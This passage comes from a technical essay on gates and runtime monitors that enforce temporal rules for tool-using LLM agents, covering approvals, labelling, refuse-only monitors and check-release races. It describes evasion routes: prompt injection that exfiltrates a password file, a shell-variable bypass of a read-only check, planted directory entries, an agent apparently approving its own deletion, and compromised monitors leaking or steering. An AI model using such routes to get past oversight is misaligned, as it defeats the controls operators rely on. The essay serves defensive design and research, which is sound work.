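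An engineer can search for such problems by generating short histories, passing them through the projection and labeller, and looking for two that produce the same monitor input but have different correct answers. Finding none doesn't prove that the condition holds for longer histories.

### Attempts and effects

A refused message is an attempt but never becomes an effect. Ferrando considers the rule G ¬*unapprovedRequest*, applied to everything the agent attempts. A single unapproved request makes this formula false forever. If the gate refuses every action while the formula is false, the agent can't even look up an address, although no forbidden effect has occurred.

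The operator may want to stop everything, for instance to abort a task after one bad request. Otherwise, the gate should check whether the current action is allowed, given what has actually happened. The bit *s* works this way because it evaluates only the part of the running rule inside the G. A separate audit monitor can record the permanent violation.

Refused messages don't affect *s*, but other rules can go wrong if the monitor counts events that had no effect:

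| Rule | Event that had no effect | Result if the monitor counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Each approval covers one message | The gate refuses a message because of its own domain list | The approval is gone, and the gate refuses the corrected message |
| At most three refunds | The gate refuses three refunds | The customer can't get any refund |
| Approval within 6 steps | The agent retries a refused call six times | The approval expires |
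| Validate a file before handing it off | The validator crashes | The agent hands off an unchecked file |

The first three mistakes cause false refusals, while counting the crashed validation causes a false permit. In AgenticRV's example, the propositions for approvals and checkpoints therefore become true only when the tool completes successfully. The propositions for repairs and reports become true while the gate is holding the attempt, because the gate has to check a repair or report before it happens.

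For the running rule, the monitor should record a read no later than its release, and an approval only when the approval has been completed and authenticated. Doing the reverse can release a forbidden message:

| Mistake | Sequence | Why the message gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the read on completion | The gate releases the read, the model receives the file, the agent attempts a message, the completion event arrives | *s* is still true when the gate checks the message |
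| Recording the approval on request | The agent reads the file and asks a manager for approval, the agent attempts a message, the manager says no | The request has already set *s* to true |

A read's completion event may also be marked as a failure. The tool might time out after returning half the file, or return an error message that quotes a line from it. Keeping only successful events makes sense for approvals, but it would drop these reads.

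An approval tool can run without error and still return "refused". Before the labeller records an approval, it has to check the answer and confirm that it came from the approval service.

A manager might also approve after the gate has released a read but before the file arrives. If the monitor records the read only at release, *s* becomes true before anyone could have seen the file. The monitor can close this gap by recording *read* again on completion, though this will occasionally require an extra approval. The next section covers races between checking an action and releasing it.

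### Task identity and AgenticRV's experiments

Ferrando tested AgenticRV on an incident-response workflow that repairs a system and sends a report to an outside party. A fixed script chose the actions, so no language model was involved. The test combined two monitors:

- A temporal monitor required an approval within the last 6 steps and a checkpoint within the last 3 before a repair. It also refused any report that a true-or-false fact marked as secret.
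- A report monitor, written in ordinary code, compared the destination with a list of permitted hosts and searched the text for a string that stood in for a secret.

Seven sequences of actions produced 34 decisions, six of them about unsafe requests.

| Active monitors | Unsafe requests executed (of 6) | Safe requests refused (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| Temporal monitor | 2 | 0 |
| Report monitor | 2 | 0 |
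| Both | 0 | 0 |

On its own, the temporal monitor missed a report to a forbidden host because it never received the destination. It also missed a secret report that the labeller had marked as harmless. Its temporal logic wasn't at fault, since Ferrando found that its verdicts matched those of an independent program on all 1,554 sequences of up to four events. The report monitor missed one repair without an approval and one with an approval that was too old, because it had no record of earlier events.

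Another test split the events between two sources. The approval tool ran inside the workflow, while the agent reached the reporting tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. Each report needed an approval for the same incident. The report monitor ran throughout, and Ferrando varied only which events the temporal monitor received.

| Input to the temporal monitor | Unsafe reports sent (of 6) | Safe reports refused (of 2) |
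|---|---|---|
| Both sources, with incident numbers | 0 | 0 |
| Both sources, without incident numbers | 1 | 0 |
| MCP only, with incident numbers | 0 | 2 |

The unsafe report that got through was about incident B, but a person had approved a report on incident A. Without the incident numbers, the monitor can't distinguish this history from one with an approved report on A, so the observation condition fails. When the monitor received only MCP events, it never received an approval, so it refused every report, safe or unsafe.

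An operator who keeps a separate *s* for each task needs the same kind of number on every event. The number must come from code the agent can't influence. Otherwise, the model could attach A's number to a report on B. In Ferrando's test, the application sets the number before the workflow starts, and nested calls inherit it.

These tests show that missing observations cause the errors the condition predicts. Ferrando constructed the requests and requirements himself, so the tests don't measure how often unsafe actions would get through in real use. They also don't cover concurrent tasks or remote services, because the requests ran one at a time against tools that kept their data in memory. He also connected a small language model to the temporal monitor, but ran each of four scenarios only once.

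### Shell commands and scripts

A single shell call can do many things. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 used a median of four commands per shell call on one benchmark and two on another, not counting code embedded in the commands. If the monitor receives only one event per tool call, one event may have to represent a download, a confidential read and an upload.

One approach is to analyse each command's text before running it. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) parses the command, undoes simple disguises, works out which files it touches and sends unclear cases to a language model. The system wrongly flagged 0.91 percent of harmless commands. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 85.64 percent on a test set balanced between harmful and harmless commands. These figures imply that it caught about 76 percent of the harmful ones. A labeller that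 missed a quarter of confidential reads would be a poor basis for the running rule, but the miss rate for reads may differ because "harmful" is a broader and vaguer category than *read*.

Disguised commands can also get past the parser. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 vulnerability in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where attackers could get around the check for read-only commands by using a shell variable in place of spaces and by abbreviating options. Their system refuses a command it can't parse only if the text contains signs of high risk. For the running rule, it would be safer to label every unparseable command as both *read* and *send*.

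Another approach is to observe what the command does. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) note that a monitor inside the application may record only a successful "execute script" call. Their system, *AgentSight*, records file accesses, network connections and new processes in the operating system kernel, and traces them back to the agent. In one test, a web page tricked the agent into sending a password file to an outside server, and the system captured the whole sequence of events. It slowed three tasks by an average of 2.9 percent. But it matches events to the model's output and uses another model to analyse them after they occur, so it is better suited to audit logging than to blocking actions.

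*AgentKernel* (2026) combines the two levels. It checks the tool call first, derives a list of permitted system calls, and installs that list in the kernel before the tool starts. The tool and any process it launches can then make only those system calls, whatever the tool's code contains. The kernel still can't distinguish a permitted connection that carries a salary list from one that carries a software update.

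The simplest way to label a script correctly is to restrict what it can do. A script without network access can't be a *send*, as long as nothing else later transmits its output. A script that can't open the confidential folders can't be a *read*. If a script can do both, the labeller should apply both labels, and the gate will refuse it. The agent then has to read and send in separate calls, with an approval in between.

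### Replaying recorded attacks

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how well temporal rules work, using only existing records of agents' behaviour. It converts recorded tool calls into labelled events and checks them against five general rules. Each rule forbids one class of risky action, such as deletions, payments or external messages, unless an approval came earlier.

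The recordings came from AgentDojo and from STAC, a collection of attacks built from calls that look harmless individually. The AgentDojo figures are for GPT-4o without any added defence.

| Recordings | Runs flagged |
|---|---|
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| STAC attacks | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| Harmless AgentDojo runs | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |

A gate that interfered with 29 percent of harmless runs would be hard to use, and Kekatos and colleagues recommend these rules only for choosing runs for a person to review. Even that review could be tedious, because if one run in a hundred contained a successful attack and the rest were harmless, only about 2 percent of the flagged runs would be attacks.

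On STAC, MonPoly and three other monitors flagged the same 347 attacks. This agreement is good evidence that they evaluated the formula correctly, but not that the labels were correct, because all four monitors received the same labelled events.

The AgentDojo results also provide little evidence about temporal logic. The recordings contain no approvals, so each rule flags every action in its class, and Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would give the same verdicts. History helps in a more specific rule, which flags a bank transfer only if the payee has never appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. Compared with flagging all transfers, this rule reduced the number of harmless banking runs flagged from 11 to 6 out of 25, but detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2 to 70.0 percent.

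Kekatos and colleagues report that this improvement is statistically significant. Across all the models' harmless banking runs, 75 went from flagged to unflagged. None could have gone the other way, because the specific rule can only remove flags, so the sizes of the changes are more informative than the significance result. In the GPT-4o runs, the rule removed nearly half the false alarms and lost about an eighth of the detections.

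### Labelling errors

Kekatos and colleagues labelled tools by searching their names for keywords. The approval keywords originally included "ack", for "acknowledge", which also matched *invite_user_to_slack* and *remove_user_from_slack* because "slack" ends in "ack". The recordings contained 595 such calls, and each one counted as an approval and kept every rule from firing for the rest of the run. After they fixed this, detection on the Slack tasks rose from 40.3 to 63.9 percent.

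They then compared the corrected labels with labels they assigned by hand to 54 tools. The main label matched for 47. The keywords found only four of the six tools that send data out, so a monitor for the running rule would never check messages sent through the other two.

The consequences of an error depend on the label. If a labeller misses 5 percent of confidential reads, an agent that reads one confidential file and then sends a message has a 5 percent chance of a false permit. Wrongly labelling a harmless file *read* only leads to an unnecessary approval. A false *approve* is worse because it clears all earlier reads. If a classifier makes this mistake independently on 1 percent of events, the chance of at least one false approval in 100 events is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Approvals should therefore come from a dedicated channel, not from a classifier that reads the agent's activity.

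Using a language model is more reasonable for labels such as *read*, which depend on a document's meaning. Alamdari and colleagues have a model label the events and a temporal monitor track their order. In their experiments, even small labelling models with a monitor matched or outperformed frontier models that judged the whole history. The frontier models got worse at judging order as the relevant events moved further apart and the number of rules grew. Using a monitor to track order removes those errors, but the model can still mislabel events.

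A labeller can also report its uncertainty. In the medical-evacuation study, Kekatos and colleagues add "presumably satisfied" and "presumably violated" to the two definite verdicts, and let the operator choose which verdicts cause a refusal. They also record which checks each verdict depends on. For the running rule, an operator could refuse messages after a "presumably confidential" read and ask a person to classify the file.

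One of the STAC attacks consists of four calls by the agent: *search_db*, *read*, *confirm_for_deletion* and *delete*. The monitor treats the third call as an approval because its name contains "confirm", so it doesn't flag the deletion, even though no person appears in the sequence. Kekatos and colleagues attribute all 136 undetected STAC attacks to actions outside their five classes. But deletion is one of those classes, so at least one attack was missed because the agent had apparently approved its own action.

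Ferrando explicitly excludes such evidence. In his MCP test, the arguments of one report included a claim that somebody had approved the report. The projection dropped the claim, and the gate refused the report. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* gives the general principle that evidence an agent can produce itself must never raise the limit on what it may do. This covers test results and a record of past success as well as statements about approval.

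### History that an attacker can write

The payee rule depends on earlier account data, which an attacker may be able to add to. Kekatos and colleagues inserted one line, formatted like a directory entry and naming the attacker's account, into the text the agent had read. This made the payee look familiar in 94 percent of the 403 attacks the rule had flagged. A similar line removed 99 percent of the 203 flags from a rule about unfamiliar email recipients. Mentioning the account in an ordinary sentence had no effect, because the labeller recognised only structured fields.

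Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by trusting a value only if it came in the response to a lookup that the agent had made. None of the inserted lines worked afterwards, and the rules flagged exactly as many attacks and harmless runs as before. They limit the claim to the attacks they tested, and note that a compromised lookup tool would defeat the fix. An attacker may be able to get around it more easily by sending the victim one cent. The attacker then becomes a genuine sender in the account history, and the next lookup will return the attacker's account.

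The running rule has the same weakness if the labeller decides who is outside the company by looking for directory entries in text. A planted entry could make the labeller treat an attacker's address as internal, so *send* would be false for messages to that address. The labeller should query the company directory directly.

Existing benchmarks rarely contain the information needed to test such rules. Kekatos and colleagues searched for explicit approvals and found none in 6,899 AgentDojo runs, six in 483 STAC attacks and two in the 571 records of R-Judge, a benchmark for recognising unsafe behaviour. None of the three benchmarks includes timestamps or the level of trust in each piece of data. Better logging wouldn't produce approvals in AgentDojo, because the user writes one message at the start and never gets a chance to approve anything.

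τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, shows that approvals can be recorded. In 52.5 percent of its 1,980 conversations, the user gives permission before the agent changes anything. But τ-bench contains no labelled attacks, so it can't measure detection.

Kekatos and colleagues propose that benchmarks record twelve fields for every event: timestamp, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval number, session number, state before, state after, and trust level. This would make it possible to test rules about approvals, provenance and time limits. However, none of the fields records whether an event is an attempt, a release or a completion. The states before and after may show whether a deletion went ahead, but a read normally changes nothing, so a refused read and a successful one could produce identical records.

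## Letting an untrusted monitor refuse but never permit

Bad labels, lost state and bugs make a temporal monitor return wrong verdicts, and an attacker might take it over. If the gate accepts only objections from the monitor, none of these failures can make the gate break its own policy, because it releases an action only when that policy permits the action and no objection has arrived.

Let *P*(*g*, *a*) be true when the gate's policy permits action *a* in gate state *g*. The state holds whatever the policy depends on, such as approvals, quotas and the list of permitted domains. Let *m* be everything the monitor has sent by the deadline, and let *O*(*m*, *a*) be true when *m* contains a valid objection to *a*. The combined decision is

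$$R(g,a,m) = P(g,a) \land \neg O(m,a)$$

If *P*(*g*, *a*) is false, the right-hand side is false whatever *m* is. Therefore

$$\forall g,a,m:\quad R(g,a,m) \Rightarrow P(g,a)$$

The proof makes no assumption about how the monitor works, so it covers a monitor that has crashed or that sends deliberate falsehoods.

| Gate's policy | Monitor's output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| permits | objection | refused |
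| permits | nothing, an approval or unreadable data | released |
| forbids | anything | refused |

Agent harnesses don't always combine verdicts this way. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) lists failures in which an "allow" from a hook (an add-on that runs before each tool call) overrides a deny rule, or an old "always allow" overrides a newer prohibition. Its remedy is to evaluate deny rules before any hook runs, though the harness it describes doesn't yet do this. The hooks in *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) can deny a call, endorse it or leave it to the host's own permission check. The stated aim is for hooks only to narrow what the host permits, which requires the host to run its own check even after a hook endorses a call.

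Linux made the same choice for its security modules. According to LWN's *Authoritative hooks*, the original patch let modules veto operations but not grant new kinds of access, partly for fear that the modules would create security holes. The drawback is that some schemes, such as access control lists, need hooks that can grant access. Vetoes also combine without conflict. In a 2022 exchange with Cyberax, the kernel developer Casey Schaufler asked what should happen if one module allowed an operation and another refused it. If modules can only refuse, any refusal blocks the operation, so an operator can add a second monitor without deciding which one takes precedence.

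### From one decision to a whole run

The result so far covers one decision in one state. An objection also changes later states, and can lead the gate to release an action it would otherwise have refused. Suppose the gate's policy blocks the newsletter tool once the agent has opened the customer database. The agent asks to open the database and then to send a newsletter. Without a monitor, the gate lets the agent open the database and then refuses the newsletter. If the monitor objects to opening the database, the database stays closed, so the gate releases the newsletter.

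The database stayed closed, so this isn't a false permit. But it means that to prove safety, we have to compare the monitored run with a run of a different agent that never asked to open the database, not with what the same agent would have done without a monitor.

Suppose the gate alone guarantees some property of the effects in each run, whatever the agent requests and whatever people and other systems do. Take any run of the gate with the monitor, and cross out every request that the gate's policy permitted but an objection stopped. Now let a scripted agent make the remaining requests, at the same moments, to a gate without a monitor. The two gates pass through the same states:

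- Both start in the same state and receive the same outside events, such as approvals and clock ticks.
- At a crossed-out request, the scripted agent does nothing, and the monitored gate refuses without changing its state.
- If the policy forbids a request, both gates refuse it and make the same update, such as adding one to a count of failed attempts.
- If the monitored gate releases a request, its policy permitted it. The other gate is in the same state, so it releases the request too, and both make the same update.

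By induction, the states match at every step, so both runs have the same effects in the same order. The guarantee covers every possible agent, including the scripted one, so it holds for the scripted agent's run and therefore for the monitored run.

Control theorists use the same structure when they add a supervisor to a machine, which they call the plant. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) restates the standard definition, in which an event can extend a supervised run only if the supervisor enables it and the plant could have produced it without the supervisor. Every supervised run is therefore also a run of the plant. Here, the plant is the gate together with every agent it might face.

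A monitor that can only refuse actions can still break some guarantees. Suppose an operator has scripted an agent to back up a database before migrating it, but the gate's policy doesn't require the backup. If the monitor blocks the backup and the script continues, the database is migrated without one. The proof doesn't cover "no migration without a backup" because that was true of this agent but not of every agent. The operator should put the requirement in the gate's policy.

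Guarantees that compare several runs can fail too. Suppose the gate keeps salaries from the agent, but the monitor receives them because its labeller inspects the payroll files. A compromised monitor could object to the agent's daily status email whenever the director's salary is above a certain figure, and an outsider would learn whether it is from whether the email arrives. An agent that didn't know the salary could have produced each run, but the difference between the runs reveals whether the salary is above that figure. Sending the monitor only the true-or-false facts its rule needs reduces this leak.

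### A watchdog that can only reject

In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) uses a similar argument for a component that rejects requests. His gate, SoundGate, holds any action that needs approval until somebody decides. Since the approver may never answer, he proposes a watchdog, a separate program that rejects a held action after a time limit.

Khan had already verified the gate's decision logic using a model in TLA+, a language for describing how systems change state. In the model, any client can approve or reject any request at any step. A gate with a watchdog can produce only some of the model's behaviours, so any safety property that holds for the whole model still holds when the watchdog is added, without a new proof.

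The model also lets any client approve. A watchdog that approved everything would therefore satisfy the verified properties, which require a recorded decision before release but don't require that the right person made it. Khan leaves it to the operator to ensure that approvals are authentic. Restricting the watchdog to rejections matters because it protects the authenticity of approvals, which the model doesn't cover.

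The restriction depends on cryptographic keys. Khan authenticates decisions with a code computed from the message and a shared secret. A watchdog that has the approval screen's secret can therefore produce valid approvals as well as rejections. The watchdog should have its own key, and the gate should accept nothing but rejections from that key. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) applies this principle throughout its system by trusting each key only for its configured role.

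In Khan's tests, a watchdog with a half-second limit rejected a held action, and neither resubmitting the action nor a late but valid approval reversed the rejection. If his watchdog crashes, the action stays on hold, whereas if an advisory monitor crashes, the gate releases whatever its own policy permits.

### Updating the gate's state too early

The proof for whole runs assumes that a vetoed request leaves the gate's state unchanged. An engineer can break this by updating the state as soon as the policy check passes. Suppose the gate's policy allows the agent to publish a report only after redacting it:

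1. The agent asks to redact the report. The policy permits this, and the gate records "redacted".
2. The monitor objects, so the redaction never runs.
3. The agent asks to publish. The gate finds "redacted" on record and releases the original report.

Here, a monitor that can only refuse has caused the gate to permit an action that the gate's own policy forbids. To prevent this, the gate must wait for the final decision before it changes anything. For a record such as "redacted", it must also wait until the tool reports success.

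In *Agenra*, an admitted request uses up quota even if the tool then fails, and nothing restores it. Counting vetoed requests against the quota as well would cause false refusals but no false permits.

Files and network connections count as state too. Sistla and colleagues run each shell command in a disposable copy of the file system, hold its network requests at a proxy, and commit the results only if the policy permits every action so far. The check must happen before the requests are sent because an upload can't be undone. Sistla and colleagues also proved in Lean that a denial leaves the policy engine's state unchanged.

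### Races between the check and the release

Waiting for the monitor creates a gap between the policy check and the message's release. Suppose the gate finds a partner's domain on its allowlist and gives the monitor two seconds to refuse a message to that domain. One second later, the operator removes the domain. If the gate sends the message because the monitor didn't refuse it, the gate breaks its own policy, even though the monitor worked correctly.

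The gate should therefore recheck its policy at release, but *Atomic Decision Boundaries* (Fernandez, 2026) shows that a recheck alone isn't enough. In the paper's counterexample, a system checks an action in state $s$ and records that it may go ahead. Something outside the system's control then changes the state to $s^*$, where the policy forbids the action, but the system carries it out anyway because of the recorded decision. Adding another check just before the action shortens the gap in which the state can change but doesn't close it, and neither do more detailed policies or fresher data. The check and the release must form one step that nothing can interrupt.

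The theorem assumes that outside changes can happen at any moment between the check and the action. A lock that prevents such changes is one way to make the check and the action a single step. The result is therefore close to a definition, but it matters in practice. Fernandez concludes that common policy engines such as Open Policy Agent and Cedar can't give the guarantee by themselves, because the calling application acts after the engine has answered. He also proves that a request on hold for a supervisor needs a single-step check and action when the answer arrives. The same applies to a request waiting for a monitor's objection.

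For the refuse-only gate, the procedure is:

1. Check the policy, and refuse at once if it forbids the action.
2. Send the request to the monitor and wait without locking the gate's state, so that revocations can still take effect.
3. When the wait ends, lock the state. Refuse if an objection or cancellation has arrived, or if the policy now forbids the action.
4. Otherwise, record the release, make the updates that belong to it, hand the action to the tool and unlock.

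The lock protects only facts stored in the gate. If another service holds an approval, the tool's service has to check the approval in the same step as the write. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an agent that prepares a software deployment just before someone revokes its only approval. The software and the target haven't changed, so a check of their version numbers passes and the deployment goes ahead. In the paper's design, the approval service issues an expiring reservation for one exact action, and the receiving service uses it up as part of the write.

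He tested this with three models working through OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. A publishing service that checked only the resource carried out all twelve production writes whose approval had been revoked, while one that checked authority at the moment of writing carried out none. He also found that LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, runs approved calls without rereading the approval. His checks added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds.

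Measures that only make stale checks less likely seem to help less. *Mind the Gap* (2025), the first study of these races between check and action in language-model agents, combined prompt rewriting, monitoring for changes, and merging the check and the action into one tool. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that this combination cut the rate of vulnerable runs from 12 to 8 percent on 66 tasks.

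The wait also has to happen at the gate. Khan tested five agent frameworks that can pause for approval before an action, including LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK. In all five, the pause stopped only one branch of the agent's work, so an action in a parallel branch could go ahead before anyone had decided. This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs when he used real models on unmodified frameworks. It didn't happen on more natural customer-service tasks, because the models made their changes one at a time. An engineer who used a framework's pause to wait for the monitor would have the same problem.

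Parallel requests can also defeat the temporal rule. Suppose one helper tries to send an external message while *s* is true, and the monitor finds no violation. Before the gate releases the message, another helper requests a confidential file and gets it. The effects then occur in the order *read*, *send*, without an approval. The gate can prevent this by releasing requests in the order it sent them to the monitor.

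### Limiting the monitor to objections

Both proofs treat the message *m* as the monitor's only influence on the gate. A monitor with write access to the gate's database could insert an approval and then send no message. One that holds the mail server's password, perhaps to look up earlier messages, could send the confidential file itself. A monitor that runs as a plugin in the gate's process could overwrite the list of permitted domains in memory.

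*Secure System Virtualization* (2020) describes a hypervisor, a small program that divides one computer into virtual machines. It runs a trusted monitor in one machine and an untrusted copy of Linux in another. A theorem about the design establishes that nothing the untrusted machine does can change the monitor's state. The same arrangement could protect a gate, with the gate in the trusted machine and the temporal monitor in the untrusted one.

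A monitor's silence can also lead the people who run the gate to loosen its policy. Suppose an operator sees no objections for six months and replaces the list of permitted domains with "any domain", because they expect the monitor to catch any leak. If the monitor has been broken all that time, the agent can now write to anyone. Each release still follows the gate's policy, but the policy forbids far less than before.

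The same mistake can occur in software, for instance when a gate skips its own slow scan of attachments because the monitor hasn't objected. The policy then becomes *P*(*g*, *a*, *m*), and the simple proof no longer applies. Before relaxing any check, the operator should consider whether the new policy would be acceptable with the monitor switched off.

### Revocations, stops and rollbacks

An objection must never block a revocation, a stop or a rollback. Suppose a manager revokes the agent's permission to issue refunds, and the monitor objects. If the gate honours the objection, the permission remains and the next refund goes out. That refund would be allowed if we removed the revocation from the run, but the manager did revoke the permission. The proof lets us remove an agent's requests, but not people's actions, because the guarantee covers every agent, including one that never made those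 requests.

In supervisory control, a supervisor may likewise disable only controllable events (*Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors*, 2020). *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) similarly lets a safeguard suppress only events that the system controls, so it cannot suppress a user's actions. In a machine, uncontrollable events are often physically impossible to prevent. But a gate could block a manager's revocation, so its designer has to rule this out.

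Rollbacks are less clear-cut because an agent may request them. Suppose an agent opens a firewall port for a test and then asks to close it. A veto would leave the port open. The gate can't rely on every agent to close its ports, so it may close them itself after ten minutes, and a veto would break that guarantee. The operator should exempt the gate's own rollbacks from the monitor's veto, along with a short list of agent requests that only remove access. Exempt requests must still pass the gate's policy. They shouldn't contain free text, or an agent could put confidential data in the "reason" field of a rollback that notifies an outside supplier.

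A stop must also apply to requests that are already waiting. SoundGate drops a cancelled run's held actions and checks for cancellation before anything else, so it refuses a late request from that run even if someone has approved it.

### The interface

The connection between gate and monitor has four parts:

| Part | Requirement | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Event feed | Runs only from gate to monitor, with numbered events and a queue of limited length | A slow or hostile monitor holding up the gate or changing its data |
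| Objection | Names one pending request, gives a reason code from a fixed list and carries a signature from a key valid only for objections | An old or forged objection blocking other work |
| Deadline | The gate's own clock ends the wait | A dead monitor stopping the agent forever |
| Isolation | A separate process or virtual machine without credentials or network access, and with limits on memory and processor time | A compromised monitor acting on its own or starving the gate of resources |

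The feed must contain each request in its final form. Zheng and Yang give an example in which a policy check approves a payment to an alias, "merchant 9", and a later component replaces the alias with an attacker's account number. A monitor that receives only the alias could not check which account the money goes to.

Approvals and objections need different treatment when a request changes. In *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a user's confirmation applies to a digest of the complete call (a short code that changes whenever any argument does), so an altered call needs a new confirmation. If an objection applied only to a digest, the agent could avoid it by adding a comma to the refused message. The monitor could object again, but if it had crashed in the meantime, the altered message would be sent. A cautious operator can block all external messages after one objection until a person has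 reviewed the session, though this causes more false refusals.

A forged objection can block an action but can't permit one, so the gate's policy doesn't depend on the signature. The signature keeps forged objections from stopping the agent's work. The gate still has to parse the monitor's messages with its own trusted code, which is a good reason to keep them short and in a fixed format.

If the refusal sent back to the agent includes text that the monitor wrote, a compromised monitor can use it for prompt injection, for example by telling the agent to forward its files to a permitted partner. The gate's guarantee still holds, because it covers every agent, including a misled one, but the agent might do anything the policy permits. In the formal model of *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026), a refused call has no effect and returns a fixed failure value. A gate can safely provide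 more detail by turning the reason code into a sentence and adding the file's name from its own log.

Waiting for the full deadline every time would be slow, so the monitor may also send a "finished" message when it has checked a request and found no violation. This message only ends the wait, and the gate still has to recheck its policy. A false "finished" therefore has the same effect on the policy as silence.

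### False refusals, denial of service and delay

Even a careful policy blocks some harmless work. Sistla and colleagues used one policy for all tasks, and it blocked 2.3 percent of benign runs on one coding benchmark and 5.0 percent on another, counting only runs whose actions their system could fully trace. Wrongful refusals add up when an operator installs several monitors. If ten monitors each wrongly stop 3 percent of tasks, independently of one another, together they wrongly stop 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26 percent.

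Some false refusals are unavoidable when a rule restricts what a system is able to do, as the earlier rule about invoices and bank details does, because a single run can't show whether the system complies. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) analyses a rule of this form. A monitor can enforce it by suppressing both actions, but this also blocks a harmless system that could perform only one of them.

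A compromised monitor can refuse every action and stop the agent entirely. Neither proof rules this out, since both cover only what the gate releases. Zheng and Yang also exclude denial of service from their guarantees. Supervisory control has a separate design goal, "nonblocking", which requires that the system can always still reach an acceptable end state, and an untrusted monitor can't guarantee this.

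Selective objections are harder to notice. A monitor can block one option to steer the agent towards another that the gate also permits. In Santos-Grueiro's OpenHands tests, the agents published to a separately authorised staging server in eleven of twelve cases after the service refused a production release. This was the right response because the instructions named that fallback. But a hostile monitor could use the same flexibility to push an agent from a cheap supplier to an expensive one.

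An operator can limit this damage by alerting a person when the monitor objects too often, say 20 times in an hour. That person can override individual objections without threatening the gate's guarantee, because the gate still checks its own policy before releasing an action. Switching the monitor off automatically at that point would be worse, because an attacker who controls the agent could remove the monitor by making 20 forbidden requests.

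Delay depends mostly on the labeller and the deadline. SoundGate adds about a millisecond per write, but a language model that labels documents may take a second or more. If the monitor has crashed and the deadline is two seconds, an agent that makes 200 calls waits nearly seven minutes in total. A shorter deadline reduces the wait, but more objections arrive too late.

### Missed objections

A late objection has the same effect as no objection. Suppose that, in the earlier case of an unapproved message to a partner on the gate's list, the monitor still has its record of the read. It should object, but its labeller takes three seconds and the deadline is two, so the gate sends the message.

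Both proofs hold in this case, and the run has the same effects as one without a monitor. But the release is a false permit under the temporal rule, and a wrong label or a compromised monitor would have had the same result. The refuse-only design adds protection when the monitor works, but it can't guarantee the temporal rule when the monitor fails. Such a guarantee would require the gate to refuse the message until it received a clearance, but a false clearance could then release it.

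## Guaranteeing the temporal rule when the monitor may fail

Suppose the gate keeps no record of what the agent has read and relies on the monitor for that. The agent tries to send an external message. In history A, it has read nothing confidential, so the running rule allows the message. In history B, it has read the salary list and nobody has given approval since, so the rule forbids it. The gate's own state *g* is the same in both histories, so the gate can distinguish them only by the monitor's output *m*.

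If the monitor can fail in arbitrary ways, no gate can handle both histories correctly. Let *R*(*g*, *a*, *m*) be the gate's decision on the message *a*, however the gate computes it, and let *m*₁ be the output of a working monitor in history A.

- If *R*(*g*, *a*, *m*₁) is true, a compromised monitor can send *m*₁ in history B. The gate then has exactly the same inputs as in history A, so it releases a forbidden message.
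- If *R*(*g*, *a*, *m*₁) is false, the gate refuses the message in history A, although the rule allows it and the monitor is working.

In the refuse-only design *m*₁ is silence, which counts as an output, so a monitor that has only crashed can cause the false permit. Having the gate decide at random doesn't help either. If it releases the message with probability *p* on these inputs, it releases a forbidden message with probability *p* in history B and refuses an allowed one with probability 1 − *p* in history A, so the two error rates always add up to 1.

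The argument applies the observation condition of Ferrando to the gate instead of the monitor, and extends it from missing information to false information. It also shows what a solution has to achieve. Let *M*(τ) be the set of outputs that a faulty monitor could send after history τ, and let $m_\tau$ be the output of a working one. For every allowed history τ and every forbidden history τ′, the design must satisfy

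$$g(\tau) = g(\tau') \;\Rightarrow\; m_\tau \notin M(\tau')$$

If it does, the gate can release the message when it receives a correct output for some allowed history that matches its state, and otherwise refuse the message. A designer can meet the condition by having the gate remember more, by requiring evidence that the monitor can't fabricate, or by proving that the monitor never sends a wrong output. Each option adds to the trusted computing base for the temporal rule.

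### Requiring a clearance

The simplest change to the refuse-only design is to make the gate wait for a positive message. If *C*(*m*, *a*) is true when *m* contains a valid clearance for *a*, the decision becomes

$$R(g,a,m) = P(g,a) \land C(m,a)$$

A crashed monitor sends no clearance, so the gate blocks the request. Each clearance must identify the exact request and the last event the monitor had processed. Suppose the monitor clears a message after processing 41 events, but the gate has meanwhile released a confidential read as event 42. The gate can then detect that the clearance is out of date and request a new one.

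Ferrando gives conditions under which such a gate enforces a rule. Let *L* be the set of permitted sequences of effects. It includes the empty sequence, and every beginning of a permitted sequence is also permitted. Let *u* be the effects so far and *x* the effect the agent wants next. The conditions are:

1. Every effect passes through the gate.
2. The gate handles effects one at a time, so it checks *x* against the effects that have really happened.
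3. The gate rejects *x* whenever *ux* is not in *L*.
4. A rejection or a failure stops the release, and the code that connects the gate to the tools carries this out.

The proof is by induction. At the start there are no effects, and the empty sequence is in *L*. A refusal leaves *u* unchanged. If the gate releases *x*, then *ux* must be in *L*, because otherwise condition 3 would have led to a rejection. So the effects always form a permitted sequence.

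Condition 4 covers crashes and timeouts, but Condition 3 assumes that the verdict is right for every forbidden action, and we can't assume that of an untrusted monitor. A monitor that restarts with *s* set to true, or receives a wrong label, sends a false clearance, and the gate releases the message. Ferrando's software reduces one such risk by marking a monitor as out of step when it has missed events, instead of using its old state.

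To calculate how much the clearance helps, suppose an agent attempts 1,000 actions that the temporal rule forbids. The monitor is down 1 percent of the time and misses 10 percent of violations when it is running.

| | Objections only | Mandatory clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Released while the monitor is down (10 attempts) | 10 | 0 |
| Released while it is running (990 attempts) | 99 | 99 |
| Total false permits | 109 | 99 |
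| Allowed actions blocked by downtime | none | 1% |

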